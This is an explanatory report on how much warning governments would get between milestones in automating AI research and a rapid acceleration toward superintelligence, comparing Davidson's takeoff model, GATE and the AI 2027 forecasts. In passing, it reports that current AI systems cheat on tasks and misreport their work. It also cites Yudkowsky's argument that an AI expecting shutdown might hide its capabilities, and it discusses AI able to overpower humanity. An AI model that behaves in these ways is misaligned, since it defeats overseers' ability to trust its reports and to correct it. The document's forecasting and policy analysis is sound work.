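# Lead time between AI research automation milestones and rapid capability acceleration

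## Lead time and the terms needed to discuss it

AI companies are trying to build systems that can do AI research. If they succeed, AI may improve faster than it does today, because each better system would help make the next one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. They expect progress in such a period to outpace normal policymaking, so a government would need to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

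Suppose a company's AI systems pass a recognisable stage today, such as taking over all of the company's programming. How long a government has to respond before progress speeds up sharply depends on how soon the acceleration follows, if it follows at all, and on how quickly officials can find out and act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies this transition, warns that the resulting problems would need answers far faster than human institutions normally provide them.

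### How AI research works, and what automating it means

An AI researcher starts with an idea, for example that a different mix of training data will make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes code to test the idea and runs an experiment on the company's chips, often with a small model to save computing power. If the new method beats the old one, the change may go into a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Much of this work is repetitive. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, lists adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing outputs and getting more performance from the same hardware.

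Automating research means handing these tasks to AI systems, which happens piecemeal. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. These systems also sometimes cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. *Full automation* is the point at which AI systems can do all AI research work without human researchers. A company can automate much of its research without reaching that point.

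In the feedback loop, better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, since a company can run many copies of them at once. The larger workforce then produces still better systems.

The first enlargement could be very large. Chan and colleagues divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on benchmark research tasks of up to eight hours. The result is a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it cost a hundred times as much, the estimate would fall to 200,000.

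Most of the concern is about software, meaning the algorithms, data and methods of AI research, because a company can use an improved system for further research almost immediately, while better chips take months or years to manufacture. A *software intelligence explosion* is a steep acceleration of AI progress driven by software improvements alone, without more computing hardware. The main delay in this process is still the time it takes to train a new leading model, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate at about three months in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, though refining an existing model takes much less time.

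Davidson and colleagues separate the initial speed-up, when AI labour first arrives, from what happens afterwards. The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI software improves at a given moment with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Whether the multiplier keeps growing after full automation depends on the *returns to research effort* (r), the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress fades.

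Other frictions could slow the loop whatever the value of r. Experiments need computing power, and a shortage of it is called a *compute bottleneck*, which extra research labour may not relieve. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Long training runs also take time, even when a very capable system plans them.

### The parts of a lead time

A *milestone* is an observable stage in the automation of AI research that could serve as a warning. It becomes a *warning threshold* when a government or company agrees in advance to respond in a stated way once it is crossed. The *endpoint* is the event the warning is about, such as AI progress at ten times today's pace, or the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The *raw lead time* is the calendar time from milestone to endpoint.

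No government gets to use all of it. The *detection lag* runs from the crossing of the milestone until those who must act know of it and accept it. Acceptance belongs in the definition because a minister who has read a report and disbelieves it is no nearer to acting. The *response lag* runs from that knowledge until a measure takes effect. What remains is the *usable lead time*:

usable lead time = raw lead time − detection lag − response lag

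In an invented example, AI systems take over all coding at a company in January, and progress reaches ten times its old pace 18 months later. The company tells nobody for three months, and officials spend another two disputing the figures, so the detection lag is five months. Drafting an order, issuing it and getting the company to comply takes nine more months. The usable lead time is 18 − 5 − 9 = 4 months. If each lag were three months longer and the technology developed on the same schedule, the usable lead time would be 18 − 8 − 12 = −2 months, and the order would take effect two months after progress reached the tenfold pace.

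Both lags can be substantial. Chan and colleagues point out that substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. They add that existing reporting rules either cover internal research use inadequately or don't specify which indicators a company must report. They also warn of delays in responding, since legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. A threshold with an agreed response shortens this second lag because the argument about what to do has already taken place.

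Choosing an earlier milestone lengthens the raw lead time, but early signs are ambiguous. A *leading indicator* shows before acceleration that it may come, while a *lagging indicator* shows that it has begun. A signal's *diagnostic value* is how much it should change the estimated probability that rapid acceleration will follow. For instance, AI writing half of a company's code would be consistent with either rapid acceleration or progress continuing much as before, so a government that acted on it might restrict useful research unnecessarily. Calculating where a threshold would have to sit, given real lags, first requires evidence from the cases.

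### Start, endpoint and clock

Forecasters use both calendar years and *research years*. A research year is the amount of AI progress that would take one year at a specified reference pace. When progress is faster than that pace, each calendar year contains more than one research year.

Chan and colleagues estimate that, if r stayed near the average of earlier estimates and no other bottleneck emerged, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace about 17 months after full automation. Software quality would double nine times in that period, which would take about 40 months at today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The same progress therefore takes 17 calendar months but equals roughly 3.4 research years at today's pace. An official who mistook the 3.4 years for calendar time and planned legislation to match would be almost two years late.

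The 17 months begin at full automation, so they exclude the time it takes to get there from the stage where AI writes most of the code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long argued for a very sudden transition, thought in 2008 that the whole process could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes that range to the "point you measured from".

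Endpoints are just as hard to define. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI technology accelerates gradually but remains a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Someone tracking AI research in that world would see a long build-up, even though world output would jump suddenly. There is also no agreed endpoint. Davidson and colleagues call any exact speed for an intelligence explosion fairly arbitrary, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition to future work.

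### The dispute over takeoff speed

The argument about speed predates all of the systems involved. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In that passage, he didn't estimate how long it would take. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the argument as a question about growth rates, namely what a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

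In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff and classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The rate of improvement equals the effort going into making the system smarter ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). A reader's summary of *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes a line about the fast case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The scheme matters for policy because the responses open to a government depend on which of the three takeoffs it faces.

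Bostrom's categories describe how long the last stretch takes, but not what the world looks like just before it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with the fast view on this second point. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so slightly worse versions of very powerful AI should come first, and these would already transform the world. He applied the same reasoning to research. AI that slightly speeds up AI development should precede AI that significantly speeds it up, which should precede AI that radically speeds it up. As a test of this "slow" takeoff, he expected world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The takeoff would still last only a few years, which is quick by political standards.

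Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point in September 2021, in a transcript that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published that November (MIRI 2021). Yudkowsky (2021) accepted that weaker precursors always exist but denied that they must arrive early enough to be useful. He gave the analogy of a nuclear pile, where a chain reaction dies out below a multiplication factor of 1 and grows above it. Piles at 0.999 and 1.001 therefore look almost the same on paper but behave completely differently. He wrote that there was a nearly critical pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. By the same logic, AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede AI that is great at it by a month, or possibly by an hour.

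Governments have the most at stake in this disagreement because it concerns the raw lead time. On Christiano's view, partial speed-ups appear months or years ahead, so some milestones leave positive usable lead time after the two lags are subtracted. If the gap is a month, a government that needs several months to respond cannot have a positive usable lead time, wherever it sets its threshold within that gap. Only measures already in force would help. Earlier milestones would still exist, but they would be of little use for predicting when the jump would come.

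The nuclear comparison fits the shape of the acceleration better than its timing. Neutron generations follow one another in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a new leading model takes about three months to train. Davidson and colleagues cite such delays as one reason to doubt an extremely sudden transition, and a gap of an hour is hard to reconcile with present methods. Training time sets no firm minimum, however, because companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that if AI gradually reduces the human hours behind each breakthrough, the step from very few hours to none need not change much. A sudden jump requires a range of capability in which better AI yields no extra research output until it can do everything, and the essay finds little evidence of one.

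Events since then favour Christiano on the existence of visible precursors. AI systems write most of their makers' code, and Chan and colleagues judge that AI progress, though rapid, has stayed largely steady, so partial automation has come before any explosion. This only partly settles the disagreement, because both men expected things to look roughly normal for a while, and a long run of gradual gains doesn't show how far away an uncrossed threshold is. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

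Some of Yudkowsky's objections would apply even in a slow takeoff, because they concern the lags. An AI system that expected its operators to shut it down might hide its capabilities, which would lengthen the detection lag. He also doubted that visible upheaval would produce a proportionate response. His example was Covid, which moved in fairly predictable waves. He complained that regulators still kept to their leisurely pace, and that rich countries that had secured their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories.

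## Davidson's 2023 takeoff model: from one fifth of tasks automated to all of them

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the first detailed estimate of the time between partial and complete automation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), his median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Computing power and algorithms have since advanced faster than he assumed, so his dates no longer hold, but later forecasters kept much of his model's structure.

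Davidson measures the interval from when AI "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, whether or not anyone has put it to work. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A task meets this test if the switch to AI would be profitable, organisations could complete it within a year by making it a priority, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. Davidson equates the 20% threshold with AI able to add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary.

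### How the model works

The central quantity is *effective compute*, the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, each unit counts double. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For the largest training run in the world at a given time:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

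More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train, and AI able to do 20% of them would take 10^32. The ratio between the two, here 10,000, is the *effective compute gap*.

The evidence for that number is weak. The training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude in total, might close the gap. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest one or two. If the hardest tasks require training on work that lasts months rather than seconds, the gap could exceed five. He settled on four and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

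Human investment closes part of the gap without help from AI. Davidson assumed that investors and governments would at some point "wake up" to AI's value, after which spending on chips and research would climb quickly. In his simplest calculation, this growth in spending raises effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year.

Partial automation then speeds up both software and hardware research. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x). AI systems can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the benefit is limited because research still needs the other tasks. Under Davidson's best guess about how poorly one task substitutes for another, the total boost is at most 1/(1−x)³. Research therefore runs 1.25 to about 2 times as fast with 20% of tasks automated, 2 to 8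 times as fast with 50%, and 4 to 64 times as fast with 75%.

The unautomated half therefore limits research to eight times its old pace, however many AI workers a company runs on the automated half. In the model, compute also limits software research, and machinery similarly limits hardware research. Diminishing returns reduce the boosts above over time. Davidson's fit to past data gave about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research spending. That corresponds to an r slightly above 1, though it relies on what he calls a shaky estimate of how fast spending had grown.

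### Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude

Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and human investment alone covers half an order of magnitude a year. Crossing the gap then takes 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

For the effect of AI help, Davidson offers a toy calculation in which speed is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do. With 20% of tasks automated, progress runs at 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the human-only pace. At 60% it runs at 2.5 times, and at 80% at five times. If each order of magnitude of effective compute automates another 20% of tasks, the crossing takes 3.2 years, or 2.5 times less than without AI help. The same arithmetic gives the time remaining at each stage:

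| Share of tasks automated | Years left without AI speed-up | Years left with AI speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.2 |

The midpoint between 20% and 100% of tasks automated is 60%, but three quarters of the time has passed by then. A government that waited from 20% to 60% for stronger evidence would use up 2.4 of its 3.2 years.

The toy calculation leaves out diminishing returns and equipment limits. Davidson's full simulation includes them and takes about 12 years to cross the same gap of four orders of magnitude without AI help, and about 5 years with it. The speed-up is similar to the toy calculation's, but both times are longer. The simulated acceleration also comes late. In the median results, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years a decade before AI can automate everything, every 2.4 years five years before, every 1.2 years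 two years before, and every 0.2 years one year before. Anyone who waited for software progress to reach twice its earlier pace would have about two years left before full automation.

### The spread of results

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, coded Davidson's model, ran the simulations and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* to accompany his work. Each of the 10,000 runs drew a value for every uncertain assumption from a range Davidson chose. The table gives the time from 20% to 100% of tasks automated, counting only runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100. The last column gives Davidson's own estimates for research tasks, which allow for what the model omits.

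| Percentile | Whole economy, simulated (years) | AI software and hardware research, simulated (years) | AI research, Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 25 |

These percentiles reflect Davidson's uncertainty about his inputs, not observed frequencies, and different input ranges would change them. His personal estimates are wider at both ends. He gave some weight to a sudden jump in capability, which the model cannot represent, and otherwise expected ordinary delays in gathering data and deploying AI to slow the takeoff.

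The research column matters more for warning. Its endpoint is close to full automation, and its median is more than a year longer than that for the whole economy. Many of the runs treat AI research as easier to automate than other work. In those runs, Davidson explains, AI has already automated most research tasks and sped up progress considerably by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. A government watching the wider economy would therefore start responding after the acceleration had begun. With the combined lags of 14 months from the earlier invented example, it would have no usable lead time in nearly a fifth of the runs. A government that started at 20% of research tasks would run out of time before full automation in fewer than a tenth.

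Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks. He later studied this period in a separate software-only simulation.

To see which assumptions matter most, Davidson moved each one from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the rest fixed. The computation needed to train AI that can do everything had the largest effect, followed by the size of the effective compute gap. The penalty for running research in parallel (doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace) and the returns to software research came next.

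He also reran the simulation with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median interval for the economy fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 6.1. The median research interval fell less, from 4.3 years to 3.7. The sooner complete automation arrives, then, the less warning there tends to be. A low requirement shortens the interval partly because the gap cannot be larger than the distance between today's systems and complete automation. Companies would also enter the gap while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it by using more chips.

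In this model, a wider gap lengthens the warning period but also brings complete automation sooner. If the requirement for complete automation stays fixed, the warning is longer partly because useful partial automation starts earlier, and those early systems speed up the research that follows.

### What GATE changed, and what newer inputs do

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates AI development together with the world economy. It keeps three elements of Davidson's model, namely effective compute, a training requirement for complete automation, and the gap. Within the gap, each order of magnitude of effective compute automates an equal share of the remaining tasks, much as in the worked example.

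Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, whereas GATE has an imaginary planner choose it to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. In GATE, chip factories take roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, and the cost of adding computing power rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. The planner poorly represents competing companies, as Epoch acknowledges, so the model cannot show how a race between them might shorten the interval.

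The more important change for lead time is that research progress in GATE depends on total spending, without a separate count of human and AI labour. Automation speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer, which leaves more to spend. GATE does not explicitly model Davidson's direct loop, in which AI takes over research tasks and so speeds up the research. It is therefore better suited to studying investment and growth than to estimating how much warning a milestone inside an AI company would give.

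Newer data move both models' forecasts much earlier. According to *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally forecast that AI able to do nearly everything would arrive in 2040 (the median of his simulations was 2043). With updated figures for computing power and algorithms, its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. The post gives these arrival dates but no updated figure for the interval from 20% to 100% automation.

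Faster software progress would shorten that interval, and the worked example gives a rough idea of how much. Davidson assumed that software efficiency was doubling every 2.5 years, which he considered conservative, and that rising investment would shorten this to about 2.2 years. Studies cited in *GATE* found that the computation needed for a given level of accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. At Davidson's rate, software supplies about 0.14 orders of magnitude of the 0.5 gained each year. At the measured rates it would supply 0.23 to 0.40, raising the yearly total to 0.59 to 0.76. The human-only crossing would then take five to seven years instead of eight, and the crossing with AI help 2.1 to 2.7 years instead of 3.2.

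This calculation changes one input and holds the gap fixed. If complete automation needs less computation than Davidson thought, the gap may be smaller and the interval even shorter. Spending has the opposite effect, because companies that have already moved a large share of the world's chips into their biggest training runs cannot do so again. The newer data make a median below three years more plausible but don't establish it.

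### The problem of observing 20%

A government could not simply adopt Davidson's starting point as a warning threshold, because no instrument measures it. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he describes his measures of capability as "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". An official would have to list the tasks in the economy, weight them by 2020 wages, and judge whether switching each one to AI would be profitable and feasible within a year. New tasks also appear over time, some because of AI. Even careful experts could disagree widely about the total.

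In the worked example, a government that made an error of that size, believing AI could do 20% of tasks when the true share was 40%, would expect 3.2 years of lead time but have only 1.8.

AI revenue is easier to measure than the share of tasks AI can automate. In 2023 Davidson used estimates of the AI market, then between $10 billion and $100 billion, to infer that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. But revenue depends on adoption, which can lag capability by years. He expected the time between AI *actually* adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to overpower humanity to be many years shorter than the model implies, and "plausibly negative". A warning threshold based on economic impact could therefore be reached after AI is already able to overpower humanity.

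Even an accurate reading of 20% automation could leave the probability of complete automation unchanged. An optional part of *GATE* illustrates this by giving the planner several possible curves linking effective compute to automation. The curves coincide at first, then some level off and one continues to 100%. Watching automation rise along the shared stretch therefore provides no information about which curve the world is on. Epoch assumed these shapes, so they are not evidence that real automation behaves this way.

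A workable threshold therefore has to be a narrower event that someone can check, with a lead time estimated from that event. The automation figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 each cover work inside a single company, so they cannot replace Davidson's percentage. The AI Futures Project starts its takeoff forecast when AI can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. Outsiders might struggle to verify that too, but the company could test it directly by taking its human programmers off the work.

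## The AI 2027 forecast and its successor: research years turned into calendar months

The best-known forecast to start from the automation of coding accompanies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario in which a company called OpenBrain automates its AI research and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people across the board, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, one of them called the scenario roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

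*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, assumes that AI takes over coding in March 2027. Its median estimate is that superintelligence follows about a year later. In that year, AI systems would do work that would take human researchers alone roughly a century.

### Four milestones and the gaps between them

A *superhuman coder* does all the programming in AI research as well as the company's best programmer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than that programmer. People still choose most of the experiments at this stage. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for all AI research work, so research is fully automated when it arrives. A *superintelligent AI researcher* surpasses the company's best human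 researcher by twice the margin between that researcher and the median one. *Artificial superintelligence*, the final milestone, has a similar advantage over the best professionals in every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional computing power. Their research years are measured at this pace. They also estimated the progress multiplier at each milestone. A simulation combined the two, drawing a different human-only time in each run and raising the multiplier as the run moved from one milestone to the next.

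| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
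| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

The median raw lead time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is 13 months, but superintelligence arrives within about three months in the fastest tenth of simulation runs and has not arrived by 2100 in the slowest tenth. The slow runs take this long partly because the simulation holds computing power for training fixed, so nothing else drives progress once software research stalls.

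### Where the numbers come from

Few of the inputs are measurements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They estimated the four years between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher by considering several possibilities. They gave a 15% chance that the first system to master coding would already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training exercises, which human engineers could build in about two years. The remaining 60% covers cases where it would need either much more computation for training or a solution to an open scientific problem, such as learning from little data, each of which would take people about five years.

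The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about ten years' worth of research would produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce one equal to its best. Cumulative research therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years of research. If going from median to best took ten years, the same rule would give 60 years, which helps explain the wide interval.

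To get its multiplier of 5, the AI 2027 forecast starts from an estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up programming about a hundredfold. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. But faster programming could also let a company concentrate its chips on its most valuable project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they wasted computing power. Multiplying the forecast's guesses for these gains gives 5.8, which it lowers to 5.

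The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high, so they used informal surveys instead. Researchers thinking 30 times faster would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, and the surveys suggested that this would cut progress per hour of thought to about 22% of normal. The net gain is 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They then adjusted for having more researchers, all as good as the best but prone to the same blind spots, which brought the total to 26.

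A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies led to a similar figure, 24. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include a factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that factor from the answers of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The multiplier of 250 is also based on those eight people's answers.

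### Converting research years into months

A simplified calculation, separate from the published forecast, shows how four research years can take less than five calendar months. If the multiplier rises geometrically from 5 to 25 as AI advances from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, each research year takes less calendar time than the one before it.

| Research year | Multiplier at start | Multiplier at end | Calendar days |
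|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 60 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 40 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 16.7 | 27 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 18 |

The total is 145 days, or about 0.4 years. In general, if a gap contains R research years and the multiplier rises geometrically from a to b:

calendar years = R × (1 − a/b) ÷ (a × ln(b/a))

For this gap, the formula gives 4 × 0.8 ÷ (5 × 1.61) = 0.4 years. The simulated median was 0.3 years, partly because 15% of runs have no gap, which lowers the median across all runs from 4 research years to about 3.4. For the later gaps, the formula gives 0.30 years for 19 research years and 0.16 years for 95, which match the simulated medians.

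The simulated median for all three gaps together is 13 months, about four months longer than the sum of their separate medians (0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, or about nine months). The difference arises because each gap has a long tail of slow runs, and a single slow gap is enough to make a run finish late. A government that added up the typical length of each stage would therefore underestimate its typical lead time.

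The conversion is more sensitive to the size of the multiplier than to how it rises. The first gap's four research years would take 0.8 calendar years if the multiplier stayed at 5 until the very end, and 0.16 if it jumped to 25 at the start. The gap therefore lasts between two and ten months whatever path the multiplier takes between those values. Halving both values would double these times. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that they had not modelled uncertainty in the multipliers, so even their very wide intervals leave out one of the main ways the forecast could be wrong.

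Forecasters outside the project expected a slower pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about the first gap, and the forecasters' combined median was 0.55 years, compared with the project's 0.3. Three of them also estimated the gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher at one year, also compared with 0.3. Their upper limit was about two years for each gap, while the simulation's was just under one year for the first and 56 years for the second.

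### Two clocks

In a run where every gap has its median length, AI covers 4 + 19 + 95 = 118 research years in about ten months. At the start of that run, superintelligence is more than a century of human research away but only about ten months away on the calendar. An estimate of the research years remaining should therefore reassure policymakers only if it also includes the pace of research.

Laws, elections and court cases run on calendar time, as do safety tests that depend on people, such as a trial in which volunteers use a model for six weeks. At a multiplier of 25, AI software would advance by almost three research years during the trial, and the model being tested could be obsolete before anyone had written up the results. Stating a company's safety threshold in calendar time avoids confusion with research time, but it doesn't slow the research.

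Some safety work might speed up along with the research. AI systems that can run experiments to make models more capable could also test models for dangerous behaviour or write software to monitor them. A company would have to give this work enough computing power, and people would have to check the results or trust the systems that produced them. Such limits can matter a lot, since the multiplier for a superhuman coder is only 5 even though it assumes that programming runs a hundred times faster. AI-assisted safety work might fit several years of research into a lead time of a few months, but only for the parts that don't have to wait for people.

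Detection lag and response lag consist mostly of human steps, so they are subtracted from the calendar total. The hypothetical government in the earlier example, with a detection lag of five months and a response lag of nine, would act 14 months after a milestone. If the milestone is the superhuman coder, the government's usable lead time before superintelligence would be 13 − 14 = −1 month in the median case. Full automation would have happened ten months before the government's measure took effect.

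### Objections to the 2025 forecast

One common objection applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, then on this argument AI research can never run more than ten times faster. Multipliers of 25 or 250 would require AI to speed up almost everything researchers do.

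Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that shares of time don't limit progress in this way, because researchers can also advance by choosing better experiments. Suppose that setting up and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. On the simple argument, progress could at most double. But if AI chose experiments that were each three times as valuable, progress would at least triple.

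This addresses the simple version of the objection but leaves open how much better than people AI could become at choosing experiments. In the survey of eight researchers, the median answer was that a company of top researchers would make 6.25 times as much progress as a company of median ones, with a factor of 3.25 coming from their choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believed that AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. Nobody has data beyond the human range, so the later multipliers are based on extrapolation. Davidson's model assumes tighter bottlenecks, with at most an eightfold gain when AI can do half of research tasks.

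The pseudonymous critic titotal examined a companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of titotal's objections was to the assumption that the length of task AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters first replied that, despite the criticisms, they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. One of them later accepted that changes made in response might move their median significantly. The dispute is about when the lead time starts, so it does not directly affect the 13 months that follow.

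When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for the superhuman coder moved about three to five years later. The largest part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much automation before that milestone would speed up research. The old model had not properly accounted for discoveries getting harder, had ignored the computing power that experiments need, and had overstated the speed-up from partly automated research because of a programming error. The rebuilt model still lets task length grow faster than exponentially because, the project argues, an AI able to outperform people at tasks of every length would in effect have no upper limit on task length.

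### Coding and research taste in the December 2025 model

The new model covers the arrival of automated coding and what happens afterwards. Its main starting point is the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, since the AI only has to match the output of the human programmers it replaces. The model groups researchers' other skills under *research taste*, which means setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

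The project estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. After the automated coder arrives, research taste matters more. The time from there to a superhuman AI researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the systems' taste already is and how quickly it improves. The gap is longer if a system masters coding while its taste is still poor. Two companies could therefore reach the same coding milestone with very different lead times, and a regulator who measured only coding would not see the difference.

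After full automation, additional coding ability helps less and less, because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends mainly on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Simulations of software progress alone use the returns to research effort, r, to settle a similar question. The project instead compares how long each doubling of the progress multiplier takes with how long the previous one took.

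In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the median case of the new model, each would take 1.2 times as long if only taste were improving. If the first doubling took six months, for example, a ratio of 0.7 would mean that the next three took 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 months, and the multiplier would grow sixteenfold in about 15 months. With a ratio of 1.2, they would take 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, and the same growth would take about 32 months.

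The change comes mostly from a new estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the project based on how fast AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on various other measures. Those measures may be poor guides to taste, and the results vary widely. Successive doublings speed up in 38% of the simulated runs, and in 17% of runs they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast.

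A short takeoff is still possible even if doublings slow, because the new model also includes growth in the company's computing power. The model gives a 38% probability that superintelligence follows the superhuman coder at least as quickly as the 2025 median. Growing computing power also makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely than in the old simulation.

Lifland gave these probabilities for the time from automated coder to superintelligence:

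| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the three-year figure much more because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects have longer delays than those on software, so they make more difference over three years than over one. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour would shift to research that needs less computing power.

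His overall view amounts to a 30% chance of less than a year, 30% of one to three years, and 40% of more than three years, including cases where superintelligence never arrives. A single average would not show that a government that took 14 months to act after the automated coder would have at least a 30% chance of acting too late and a 40% chance of having more than 22 months to spare.

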